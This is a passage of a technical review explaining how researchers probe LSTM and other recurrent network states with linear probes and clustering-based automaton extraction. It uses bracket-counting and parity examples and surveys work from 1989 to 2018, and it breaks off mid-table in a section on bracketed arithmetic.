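# Probing the latent states of LSTM cells with linear and clustering surrogate models

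## The state of an LSTM and two kinds of surrogate model

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a kind of recurrent neural network. It processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each item to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and it became a standard tool for speech recognition, handwriting recognition, translation and other work on sequences. Anything an LSTM retains from earlier items must be in its state, because nothing else passes from one step to the next. The state is hard to interpret because it may hold hundreds of unlabeled numbers, whose roles are learned in training rather than set by a programmer.

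Researchers fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to the LSTM's states and study that instead. A linear probe is a surrogate that predicts a quantity the researcher has already chosen, such as how many brackets in a formula are still open. A clustering surrogate groups nearby states and treats each group as one state of a small finite-state machine, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a quantity first.

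### What the network carries from step to step

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write the LSTM without optional extras. At step t a layer receives an input vector x and its own two vectors from the step before, h and c. With z for the candidate, the new material that might enter memory, it computes:

```
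f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)        input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)        output gate
z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)     candidate
c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t-1} + i_t ∘ z_t             cell state
h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)                       hidden state
```

The matrices W and U and the vectors b hold the learned weights. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

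A gate multiplies another quantity. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that a gate lets everything through when its value is one and nothing when its value is zero. The forget gate sets how much of the old c is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the result leaves the cell as h.

Some LSTMs differ from this form. The 1997 design had no forget gate; this was added later and lets the network reset its own state. Some versions also add "peephole" connections, through which the gates receive c. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared a standard version with eight variants over 5,400 experimental runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant improved on the standard version significantly, and the most critical components were the forget gate and the output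 activation function (the tanh in the last line above).

That tanh also keeps the hidden state h between −1 and 1, while the cell state c can grow without limit. The cell state changes by addition and forgetting, and when the forget and input gates are both at one, an entry of c can move by up to 1 at every step. The network computes h afresh at each step as the output gate times tanh(c). *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) calls h a "fast" state and c a "slow" one. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, treat c as the actual state and h as the layer's output, so they searched c for traces of stored water.

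The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is simpler than the LSTM and has no separate c. Each new h is a weighted average of the old h and a candidate between −1 and 1. Weiss and colleagues argue that a GRU with finite precision therefore cannot count without limit in any one entry. Papers use the names of these states loosely. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses "hidden-state vector" for an LSTM's h and c joined end to end.

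### A cell that counts brackets

Strings of round brackets can illustrate most of what follows. The depth is a running sum that goes up by 1 at "(" and down by 1 at ")". A string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero.

An idealised LSTM with a single cell can track bracket depth. Its three gates are always one, its candidate is +1 at "(" and −1 at ")", and its cell state starts at zero. On the string "(()())", the cell state is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, which is the depth after each symbol. A real LSTM can only approximate this, since σ and tanh approach one without reaching it, but Weiss and colleagues use the same mechanism to show that an LSTM can act as a counter.

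Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* that an LSTM with one unit learns to count up at "(" and down at ")". In their main experiment, they trained ten three-unit LSTMs on strings of 2 to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. Nine made no errors and the tenth scored 99.98 per cent, while the median for GRUs was 84.38 per cent.

The learned counters are less tidy than the ideal one. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) examines a network whose cell state decreases by about 0.4 at each A and starts to increase at the first B. Weiss and colleagues describe counters that are slightly inaccurate, for instance adding 0.99 but subtracting only 0.98, because the gates do not fully saturate.

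### Recording the states

Both surrogates start from the same kind of recording. The researcher fixes the weights of the trained network, runs a set of sequences through it, and stores h, c or both after every item. If labels exist, each stored vector is paired with the label for that step, which for the bracket cell is the depth.

Muškardin and colleagues trained their networks on languages defined by finite automata, which are machines that move between finitely many states as they read symbols and accept or reject the string. They ran each string through both the network and the automaton and paired the automaton's current state with the network's. Lees and colleagues paired the cell states of a river-flow model with soil moisture and snow depth for the same catchment and time step. The model had received neither variable as an input or target.

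*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) studies image classifiers and compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. A probe has its own trainable parameters, but its training signal must not flow back into the network.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines probing formally. A model f maps an input x to an output, layer l of the model produces an intermediate representation f_l(x), and a probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z. The probe's score depends on f, g and the data used for each, which is easy to forget when a paper reports a single percentage.

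The last step is to score the surrogate on sequences that were not used to fit it. The data should be split by whole sequences, because neighbouring states in one sequence often resemble each other and a random split of single states would put near-copies on both sides. Sequences longer than those used for fitting are a harder test. After 100 opening and 100 closing brackets, the imprecise counter above is at 1 rather than 0, so a probe that worked well on short strings wrongly predicts an open bracket.

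A recording also covers only the situations in its sequences. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) points out that no string in the usual bracket task closes a bracket before opening it. A recording of that task therefore has no state for a depth of −1, and any reading at that depth is extrapolation.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates a quantity s as ŝ = w·c + b, a weighted sum of the entries of the state plus a constant. Least squares gives the w and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors (s − ŝ)² over the recorded steps. For the ideal bracket cell, w = 1 and b = 0, and the error is zero even at depths that the recording never reached. The probe fits a counter with steps of −0.4 equally well, with w = −2.5, because w can compensate for changes of scale and sign.

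Tanh changes the shape, which is a different case. The table gives the two states of the ideal cell and the estimates of a least-squares probe fitted on h, with each of the five depths equally common in the data.

| Depth | c | h = tanh(c) | Depth as a linear probe on h estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.964 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.995 | 2.77 |
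| 4 | 4 | 0.999 | 2.78 |

Although this probe accounts for about 68 per cent of the variance in depth, it barely distinguishes depth 2 from depth 4. Noise makes this worse, because depths 3 and 4 are 0.004 apart in h and a disturbance of 0.01 is enough to merge them. In c, the same disturbance is a hundredth of the gap between those depths.

Without noise, however, the inverse of tanh recovers the exact depth from h, so a probe flexible enough to approximate that inverse would succeed where the straight line fails. The statement "the hidden state encodes depth" is therefore true or false only for a specified probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset. Its counterexamples include GRUs that encode a token's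 position in concentric layers rather than along a direction.

When the label is a category, such as an automaton state or a part of speech, logistic regression replaces least squares. It computes a score w_k·h + b_k for each category k, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting maximizes the probabilities of the correct labels. Alain and Bengio use this form and note that the fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions.

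States often have many entries, and that brings a danger of its own. With as many free weights as recorded states, least squares can fit almost any labels, random ones included. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's measurements would then be meaningless. A penalty on the weights limits the problem:

- Ridge regression adds the sum of the squared weights to the error. This shrinks the weights and pulls those of correlated entries towards each other.
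- The lasso adds the sum of their absolute values, which drives the weights of uninformative entries to zero.
- The elastic net mixes the two.

Lees and colleagues chose the elastic net for their river model. If C stacks the n recorded cell states and s holds the matching targets, they minimise

```
(1/2n) ‖Cw − s‖²  +  αρ ‖w‖₁  +  ½ α(1−ρ) ‖w‖²
```

where α sets the total amount of shrinkage and ρ the lasso's share of it. They took α = 1 and ρ = 0.15, so the mixture leans towards ridge. Penalties have a price even on the ideal bracket cell: w drops a little below 1, and the probe reads the deepest strings as slightly too shallow.

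A probe can be trained on a target that the dataset does not supply. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, propose a strategy that the network might be following, work out the value it would have to hold at each step under that strategy, and train a probe to predict that value. Koppula, Sim and Chin, in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, train decoders to recover earlier inputs from the recurrent state.

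### Clustering surrogates

K-means is a simple way to form the groups. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number k and place k centres among the recorded states, for instance at random.
2. Assign every state to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the states in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state changes group.

Unlike a convex fit, clustering can give different results depending on where the centres start, so it is prudent to run it several times.

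The groups only partition the network's states. To build a surrogate for the network's behaviour over time, the researcher counts, for each group and input symbol, how often the network moves to each group next. If every pair of group and symbol always leads to a single group, the table of counts has the form of a finite automaton's transition table. Researchers were extracting automata from networks in this way before the LSTM was introduced.

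Suppose the recording comes from the ideal bracket cell on strings no deeper than 4. Its c takes five values, and k-means with k = 5 and good initial centres puts a centre on each. The transition table is then exact. "(" moves the machine to the group one level deeper, ")" moves it back one level, and a string is complete when the machine is in the group for depth 0.

The machine fails on deeper strings because the nearest centre at depth 5 is still the one for depth 4, so another "(" does not change its state. After six opening and four closing brackets, it has returned to the group for 0 and classifies the string as complete, although two brackets are still open. A larger k raises the limit but does not remove it, since unbounded depth needs an unbounded number of clusters. Clusters of h fail much earlier, because the noise that makes a probe confuse depths 3 and 4 also makes k-means merge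 them.

Clustering becomes even harder when a network keeps several counters at once. Suzgun and colleagues also trained eight-unit LSTMs on strings that interleave six kinds of bracket, and in one network six of the eight cell-state entries tracked the depths of the six kinds. Six linear probes with nine parameters each would be enough to read such counters. Clustering would need a separate cluster for every combination of depths, which comes to 5⁶, or 15,625, if each depth runs from 0 to 4.

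Clustering does better on some other quantities, such as whether the depth is even. A linear classifier can split the line of c values at only one point, so over depths 0 to 4 it gets at most three of the five right, which is no better than answering "even" every time. Five clusters, each with its own label, get all five right.

### What a good fit leaves open

Research on both methods raises three recurring questions. One is whether the quantity is decodable, meaning that a given kind of surrogate can recover it from the state on sequences it has not seen. For the bracket cell, the answer differs between c and h. Interpreting a score also requires a comparison. Belinkov illustrates this by asking whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low.

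An accurate probe may have memorised which label goes with which word during its own training, instead of finding anything that the network has worked out. Testing on new sentences does not rule this out, because new sentences reuse old words. Researchers try to tell the two apart using selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random labels that stay the same for each word.

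A linear probe can read a quantity that the network does not use. Suppose a second cell counts in the same way as the bracket cell but keeps its output gate shut. Its c holds the depth, and a linear probe reads it without error. However, its h is always zero, and in an LSTM without peepholes c reaches the rest of the network only through h. Setting this cell's c to any other number would therefore leave the network's output unchanged.

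Suzgun and colleagues found units in trained networks that counted the length of the string, which the bracket task does not require. Such units may not affect the output, and a plot of the state cannot show whether they do. Testing this requires intervening on the state and then measuring the network's behavior again. One such intervention is erasure, which removes directions from the state until no linear probe can recover the length better than chance.

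## Clusters of hidden states read as automata, 1989 to 1996

Researchers clustered the states of recurrent networks several years before the LSTM existed. They worked with the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1988. It has no gates or cell state and computes each hidden state h from the current input and a copy of the previous h. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained one to predict the next letter in strings from a small finite-state grammar. Such a grammar is a diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows, and a legal string spells out a route from the start to the end. In this grammar, each letter appears on two arrows and can be followed by different letters depending on the arrow, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict the next one.

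The network had three hidden units and trained on 60,000 random legal strings. The test used 70,000 strings of random letters, of which 0.3 per cent were legal. A string counted as accepted if the network predicted each of its letters as a possible next letter. The network accepted every legal string and rejected all the others. It also made correct predictions throughout legal strings more than 100 letters long.

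Cleeremans and colleagues then recorded h after individual letters in different contexts and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis. This method typically starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups, producing a tree rather than a fixed number of clusters. The main branches of the tree matched the nodes of the grammar, whichever letter the network had just read. They concluded that the network closely approximates the finite automaton behind the grammar.

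The smaller branches complicate that conclusion. Within the branch for node 5, strings ending in VV, PS, XS and SXS formed separate groups, although a finite automaton's state at node 5 is the same whichever path led there. The match between branches and nodes also depended on the network having very few hidden units. Networks with more hidden units than they needed could pass the same tests while their states clustered by arrow rather than by node. A network that handles a finite-state language perfectly therefore doesn't necessarily have one cluster per automaton state.

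When strings could have at most eight letters, a network with 15 hidden units used the extra information to track position. It correctly predicted two possible next letters after TSSXXV, but only one after TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer.

Hidden states can also hold less information than the automaton's states. In another grammar, the last letter depended on the first, but the middle was the same in both cases, so an automaton needs two copies of the middle to remember the first letter. After 2.4 million letters of training, a 15-unit network still predicted both endings regardless of the first letter. Cleeremans and colleagues then made the probabilities in the middle depend slightly on the first letter, so that retaining it helped prediction at every step. After this change, the network predicted the right ending in 66.9 per cent of trials and the wrong one in 11.3 per cent, and it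 favoured neither in the rest.

In 1990, Elman clustered words using the hidden states of a network that predicted the next word of short artificial sentences. He averaged the states for each word over all its contexts. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although the input codes for the words were arbitrary. Averaging removes the context that a recurrent state is meant to carry. In 1991, he instead plotted the trajectories of h through sentences with embedded clauses.

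### Cutting the state space into boxes

A tree of clusters shows which states are alike but not how the network moves between them. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted complete automata from networks that classified strings of 0s and 1s as legal or illegal. These were second-order networks, in which the current symbol selects the weights that the network applies to its previous state. The extraction works as follows:

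1. Cut the range of each unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N units this divides the state space into q^N boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial state and make its box the first state of the automaton.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol from there. If the next state falls in a new box, add that box as an automaton state, and in every case record the transition.
4. Repeat step 3 for each new box in the order of discovery, until no symbol leads to a new one. This is a breadth-first search.
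5. Minimise the automaton by merging states that are equivalent.

Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, defines the equivalence used in the last step. Two strings are equivalent if every continuation makes both legal or both illegal. The minimal automaton has one state for each class of equivalent strings, and a language is regular, meaning some finite automaton recognises it, only if the number of classes is finite.

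The procedure assumes that training groups the network's states into distinct regions that correspond to automaton states. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, find that most early extraction work relied on the same assumption, whether it grouped states by equal intervals, hierarchical clustering, k-means or fuzzy clustering. Muškardin and colleagues later tested this assumption, which they call the clustering hypothesis, on 1,350 networks.

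### Parity in a two-unit network

A second-order network with two units, a and b, can compute parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Unit a starts at 1 and unit b at 0, and the network accepts a string if a ends above 0.5.

```
on symbol 0:   a' = σ(w(a − b))     b' = σ(w(b − a))
on symbol 1:   a' = σ(w(b − a))     b' = σ(w(a − b))
```

For any positive weight w, a 1 switches which unit is larger and a 0 does not. With w = 3 and q = 2, each unit is either low (below 0.5) or high, and the search ends after four transitions.

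| Network state (a, b) | Symbol | Next state | Box (a, b) | Automaton transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0.953, 0.047) | high, low | even → even |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.047, 0.953) | low, high | even → odd |
| (0.047, 0.953) | 0 | (0.062, 0.938) | low, high | odd → odd |
| (0.047, 0.953) | 1 | (0.938, 0.062) | high, low | odd → even |

The network never enters the other two boxes, and the two-state machine is already minimal. With q = 20, the same network yields four states, because a boundary at 0.95 separates 0.953 from 0.938. Two stand for "even" and two for "odd". Both "even" states go to an "even" state on 0 and an "odd" state on 1, so minimisation merges them. It merges the two "odd" states for a similar reason and returns the machine in the table.

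The finer cut also exposes a shortcut in the search, which follows only the first network state it finds in each box. From (1, 0), a 0 leads to (0.953, 0.047) in the same box, so the automaton records a loop and stays there for any number of further 0s. A second 0, however, moves the real network to (0.938, 0.062), in a different box. This causes no error here because both boxes represent "even", but the procedure does not guarantee that. Giles and colleagues note that the order of the search can change the automaton it produces.

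### Choosing q, and an automaton that outperforms its network

Different values of q can give very different machines, so Giles and colleagues varied q, the number of units and the initial weights, and looked for a small machine that kept reappearing. They tested this on a random ten-state grammar they had not seen. Three of their four networks learned its first 1,000 strings. A ten-state automaton appeared at q = 2 for one ten-unit network and at q = 2, 3 and 4 for a six-unit network. The automata from other values of q were all different and usually had more than 100 states. They chose the ten-state machine, which was the correct grammar.

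The trained networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1 per cent, while the extracted automaton made no errors. Giles and colleagues count this as a success, which it is if the goal is to learn the grammar. But it is a problem for anyone trying to understand the network, because the automaton misdescribes the network on every string that the network gets wrong. A preference for small, recurring machines makes this mismatch more likely, because a machine that reproduced one network's peculiar errors would probably be large and would not recur.

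### Clusters that merge on long strings

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), replaced the boxes with k-means clusters, usually with a large k such as 20. To find a transition, they set the network's state to the centre of a cluster, fed in a symbol and found the centre nearest to the new state. After minimisation, the automata were equivalent to those behind the training data. During training, the recorded states gathered into clusters, and the network moved from one cluster to another as it read each symbol.

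The clusters did not last on longer strings. One network, trained on strings of at most 15 symbols, learned to accept strings without three consecutive 0s. On strings of up to 50 symbols, its states left their clusters, spread out along curves and eventually became indistinguishable. Zeng and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 14 of 15 successfully trained networks, and the share of strings classified correctly fell substantially with length. They attribute this to the use of continuous values to represent discrete states.

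The parity network can fail in the same way. At each step, the size d of the difference between a and b becomes tanh(wd/2), whichever symbol comes in. For w = 3, d settles at about 0.859 and the two clusters stay apart, but for any w below 2, d shrinks towards zero. With w = 1.8, the higher unit is at 0.858 after one symbol, 0.592 after ten, 0.531 after twenty and 0.501 after fifty. In exact arithmetic, the higher unit is still the right one after fifty symbols, but a disturbance of 0.01 is then enough to reverse the answer.

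Extraction with q = 2 gives the same correct parity automaton for both weights. The search stops after strings of two symbols, long before the clusters merge, so the automaton does not show the merging.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, likewise trace the decline on long strings to unstable internal states, to which the sigmoid function σ and the feedback loop both contribute. They give an algorithm for constructing second-order networks from automata instead of finding the weights by training. The construction is easy for the parity network, since any w above 2 keeps the states apart.

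Zeng and colleagues instead changed the network by putting a threshold in the feedback loop, so that each unit passes either 0.2 or 0.8 to the next step. When they added it only after training, accuracy on the training set fell from 100 to 85 per cent, because the learned clusters were in the wrong places for the threshold. They therefore trained with the threshold in place and used the gradient of the smooth function, since a step function has no useful gradient of its own. For the language without three consecutive 0s, the network's states formed six isolated points, which reduced to the correct four-state automaton. Such a network remains correct on strings of any length, but its states cluster by design, so they are not evidence that ordinary networks form clusters.

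### Kolen's objection to the partition

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), John Kolen questioned whether extraction methods can legitimately group states by nearness. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Kolen pointed out that extraction methods ignore this definition. Nearness can replace it only if states that start close together also behave alike later, and in some systems they don't.

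One of his examples is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. An observer writes A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is higher. Starting from 0.200, the record is ABCBABCB. Starting from 0.201, it is ABCBABCC. The gap between the two numbers doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.128, and by the eighth letter they are in different regions. An observer who had grouped the two starting points together would see that group lead to two different records and might take the rule to be random, and using smaller groups would only delay the split.

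A recurrent network can do the same. Kolen ran a network of three tanh units that outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 states inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step the states lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region in which the network's state moves. No finite automaton with a single next state for each box can describe this. He adds that it is also very hard to tell a small nondeterministic machine from a large deterministic one.

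This network received no input and was not trained on a language, so the example shows that this behavior is possible, not that it is usual. In the parity network with w = 3, by contrast, each step near the settled states shrinks a small difference in d to about 0.39 of its size, so two states in the same cluster keep getting closer and can be merged safely.

Kolen also argued, drawing on work with Jordan Pollack, that the observer's choice of regions can determine what kind of machine is found. Suppose an observer checks a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and each run of r's differs in length from the run of l's after it by at most one. Such pairs of runs, collected from wheels of many speeds, form a language that no finite automaton can recognise,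 because it would have to remember the length of a run that can be arbitrarily long. This language is context-free, one class above the regular languages.

If the observer instead divides the same circle into three regions, the record has three runs of nearly equal length. The language is then context-sensitive, another class higher, although the wheels have not changed. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

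The wheel example weakens the case for extraction less than this conclusion suggests. A wheel with one speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite list, so the higher class comes from pooling many wheels. A trained classifier also restricts the observer, because a region that contains both accepted and rejected states is wrong whatever the observer prefers. But the objection still partly holds. Any method that uses a finite number of boxes or clusters will return a finite machine, even for the ideal bracket counter, which is not a finite machine, so finding an automaton is no evidence that the network works like one.

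Kolen makes an exception for people who use a network only to find an automaton and then discard the network. The network's dynamics don't matter to them, and much of what Giles and colleagues wanted from extraction falls under this exception.

### Casey's theorem

Mike Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a network performing a finite automaton's computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton for that computation. He also described the attractors of such networks, the sets of states towards which they settle.

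A corollary holds that a network with finitely many units and noise in its state can perform only finite-state computations, if it performs algorithmic computations at all. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, reported that his first proof of this corollary was technically incorrect and gave a corrected one. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, found a similar limit for a broader class of systems that includes networks of spiking neurons. In their model, even arbitrarily small noise reduces the power of an analog computer to that of a finite automaton.

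A simplified argument shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the state stays within a bounded space, noise can shift it by up to ε in any direction at every step, and the network still classifies every string correctly. After reading a string, the network may be anywhere in a ball of radius ε. Two strings are not equivalent if some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other. If the balls for two such strings overlapped, the network could be in the same state after either string. It would then give the same answer for that continuation in both cases, and one answer would be wrong. Strings that are not equivalent must therefore lead to separate balls.

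A bounded space can hold only a limited number of separate balls. With two units between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, at most 45 fit, so there are at most 45 classes of strings. The language is therefore regular, and its minimal automaton has at most 45 states.

This answers Kolen for networks that meet the conditions. Small differences may grow inside a region, as long as they never move the state into a region that leads to different later outputs. Kolen's three-unit network doesn't qualify as a robust finite-state machine, because tiny disturbances change its later outputs. The parity network with w = 3 qualifies, and tolerates a disturbance of up to about 0.069 in each unit at every step, for strings of any length. With w = 1.8, any constant level of noise can reverse the network's answer once the string is long enough.

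The theorem requires the network to be correct on strings of every length, which no finite test can confirm. Of the 15 networks that Zeng and colleagues studied, 14 fail this requirement, so the theorem implies nothing about the shape of their states.

Even for a network that meets the conditions, the separation argument requires only that states with different futures stay apart. One automaton state may correspond to several clusters, as Cleeremans and colleagues found when they used more hidden units. K-means or a grid of boxes may also split a region because of its shape. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a given clustering method will find the right regions, and researchers who later extracted automata from LSTMs and GRUs had to check by experiment whether theirs did.

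Some networks also learn tasks that no finite automaton can perform. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages by using the movement of the state before it settles. An LSTM that counts brackets is a related case. Its cell state has no upper bound, so the limit on the number of balls doesn't apply, but its count isn't robust either. If noise shifts the cell state by up to 0.1 at each symbol and nothing corrects the error, the count can be off by half a bracket after five symbols.

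## From single cells to linear probes, 2015 to 2018

LSTMs that learn from ordinary text also develop counters. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They then took one cell at a time, meaning one entry of the cell state c, and coloured each character of a passage by that cell's tanh(c). A cell was interpretable if its colours followed something recognisable in the text.

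One such cell tracked line length, starting each line at a high value and falling slowly with every character until the next newline. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the brackets after an "if" in the code, and one grew stronger as the code was indented more deeply. The quote cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, a range it could not have learned directly because the error signal in training reached back only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

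The networks' gates and predictions fit this account. Some forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells summed their inputs with little loss. No cell's output gate was consistently shut, which rules out the simplest kind of idle counter, a cell whose count never reaches the hidden state h. The best LSTMs also predicted text better than a model limited to the last 20 characters, and they outperformed it on special characters that depend on more distant text.

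In a 2015 blog post, Karpathy estimated that only about 5 per cent of cells were interpretable. He described the hidden state as "largely distributed" and called many of his own readings of it slightly hand-wavy. Colouring a passage by a cell's activation gives no error rate, and anyone who searches hundreds of cells for any recognisable pattern will probably find a few by luck.

### A sentiment cell with a score

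In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used a more quantitative method to find a cell. They trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the input also alters how the previous h enters the gates, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had 4,096 units and received no labels indicating whether a review was positive. They then fitted a logistic regression to the values of tanh(c) after the last byte of each labelled text.

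The regression did better with a lasso penalty when there were very few labels. This suggested that many of the units were irrelevant, because the lasso helps most in that case. Radford and colleagues looked at which units contributed most and found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. The distribution of its final values over a set of film reviews had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88 per cent for a regression on all 4,096 units.

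They took this to suggest that a single number holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. The two scores show only that the other 4,095 units add little once this one is known, which would also be true if those units held copies of the same information. A regression on the other 4,095 units alone would distinguish between the two cases.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were positive or negative to match, although some negative reviews contained positive sentences. This is evidence that the network uses the unit. Later researchers used probes to guide similar interventions.

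### Quantities spread over many cells

A search through single cells can miss a quantity that the network encodes very accurately. Suppose each of 100 entries of h is the sum of the bracket depth and unrelated variation that is independent across entries and has nine times the variance of the depth. Each entry then has a correlation of 0.32 with the depth, so depth accounts for a tenth of the variation in that entry's colour, which nobody scanning a page of coloured text would notice. Averaging the 100 entries cancels most of the unrelated variation and raises the correlation to 0.96.

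The network can also compute such an average, because its gates and output layer receive weighted sums of all the entries of h. A depth spread over 100 entries is therefore as accessible to them as a depth stored in one. A single entry can also contribute to several quantities at once, which makes its colours hard to interpret even if each quantity is simple.

A linear probe also sums over the whole state, so it can find a quantity whether it is stored in one cell or spread across a hundred. But it can find only quantities the researcher has named, whereas Karpathy and colleagues could come across a cell they had not thought to look for.

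### The first probes on recurrent encoders

Translation systems of the time used two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence, and a decoder wrote the translation starting from the encoder's final state. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, tested whether an encoder trained only to translate also retained grammatical information. A logistic regression on the cell states of an English-to-French encoder distinguished active sentences from passive ones with 92.8 per cent accuracy. Because most sentences are active, answering "active" every time would score 82.8 per cent, ten points lower.

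Shi and colleagues repeated the test on an encoder that had learned to reproduce the English sentence instead, and accuracy fell to 82.7 per cent, no better than always giving the same answer. But if a decoder can rebuild a sentence from a state, the state must contain whatever makes the sentence active or passive. This suggests that the voice was present in the state but a weighted sum could not pick it out.

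Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, studied LSTMs trained to reproduce Wikipedia sentences. They trained classifiers on the encoder's final output to predict simple properties of a sentence, such as which of eight length ranges it fell into and which of two given words came first. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the average of the sentence's word vectors, which discards word order.

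| Property | Baseline | Averaged word vectors | LSTM encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in eight ranges | 20.1% | 45–65% | 82–87% |
| Which of two words came first | 50% | 70% | up to 91% |

The third column gives a classifier's accuracy without a recurrent network. An average of word vectors does not record word order, but the classifier also received the vectors of the two words it had to put in order, and some words usually come before others in English. The LSTM's 91 per cent is therefore best compared with this classifier's 70 per cent rather than with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

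The result for length surprised Adi and colleagues, who had not expected an average to encode it. They first suspected that certain words are typical of long sentences, but accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one. The main cause was that the entries of word vectors are spread roughly around zero, so they cancel more completely as more words enter the average, and the averaged vector gets shorter. For independent random vectors, an average over 36 words is about half as long as an average over 9. Sentence length can therefore be decoded from a representation that was not trained or designed to record it.

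Adi and colleagues also had to keep their classifiers from memorising answers. When they trained classifiers to tell whether a word occurred in a sentence and drew the wrong answers at random from the whole corpus, the classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually right. The researchers therefore drew the wrong answers only from words that were right for some other sentence.

### Two strategies for bracketed arithmetic

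Hupkes and colleagues used probes to follow a calculation step by step, rather than to detect properties of a finished sentence such as length or voice. Their networks read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and output the value. The numbers ran from −10 to 10, the only operators were plus and minus, and every operation had its own pair of brackets. They trained 20 GRUs, each with 15 units, on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most also generalized to lengths absent from training, and their errors grew slowly up to nine numbers, the longest expressions tested. Hupkes and colleagues analyzed the best of these GRUs.

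Hupkes and colleagues began by inspecting the network's 15 cells. Two changed sharply whenever the calculation should have switched from adding to subtracting, but the output layer gave one of them almost no weight. Another responded to minus signs and apparently to other things as well. The researchers found it hard to draw definite conclusions by inspection, even with so few cells.

They then wrote down two procedures that would solve the task from left to right:

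- The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At "(" it stores the result so far together with the pending operator, and starts again from 0. At ")" it retrieves both and combines them with the result of the bracket.
- The cumulative strategy keeps a single running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. A variable called the mode determines which of the two to do. A minus sign flips the mode, and a closing bracket restores the mode that applied when that bracket opened.

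Each strategy implies a definite value after every symbol. For the expression above, the values are:

```
symbol        (    5    −    (    (    2    −    3    )    +    7    )    )
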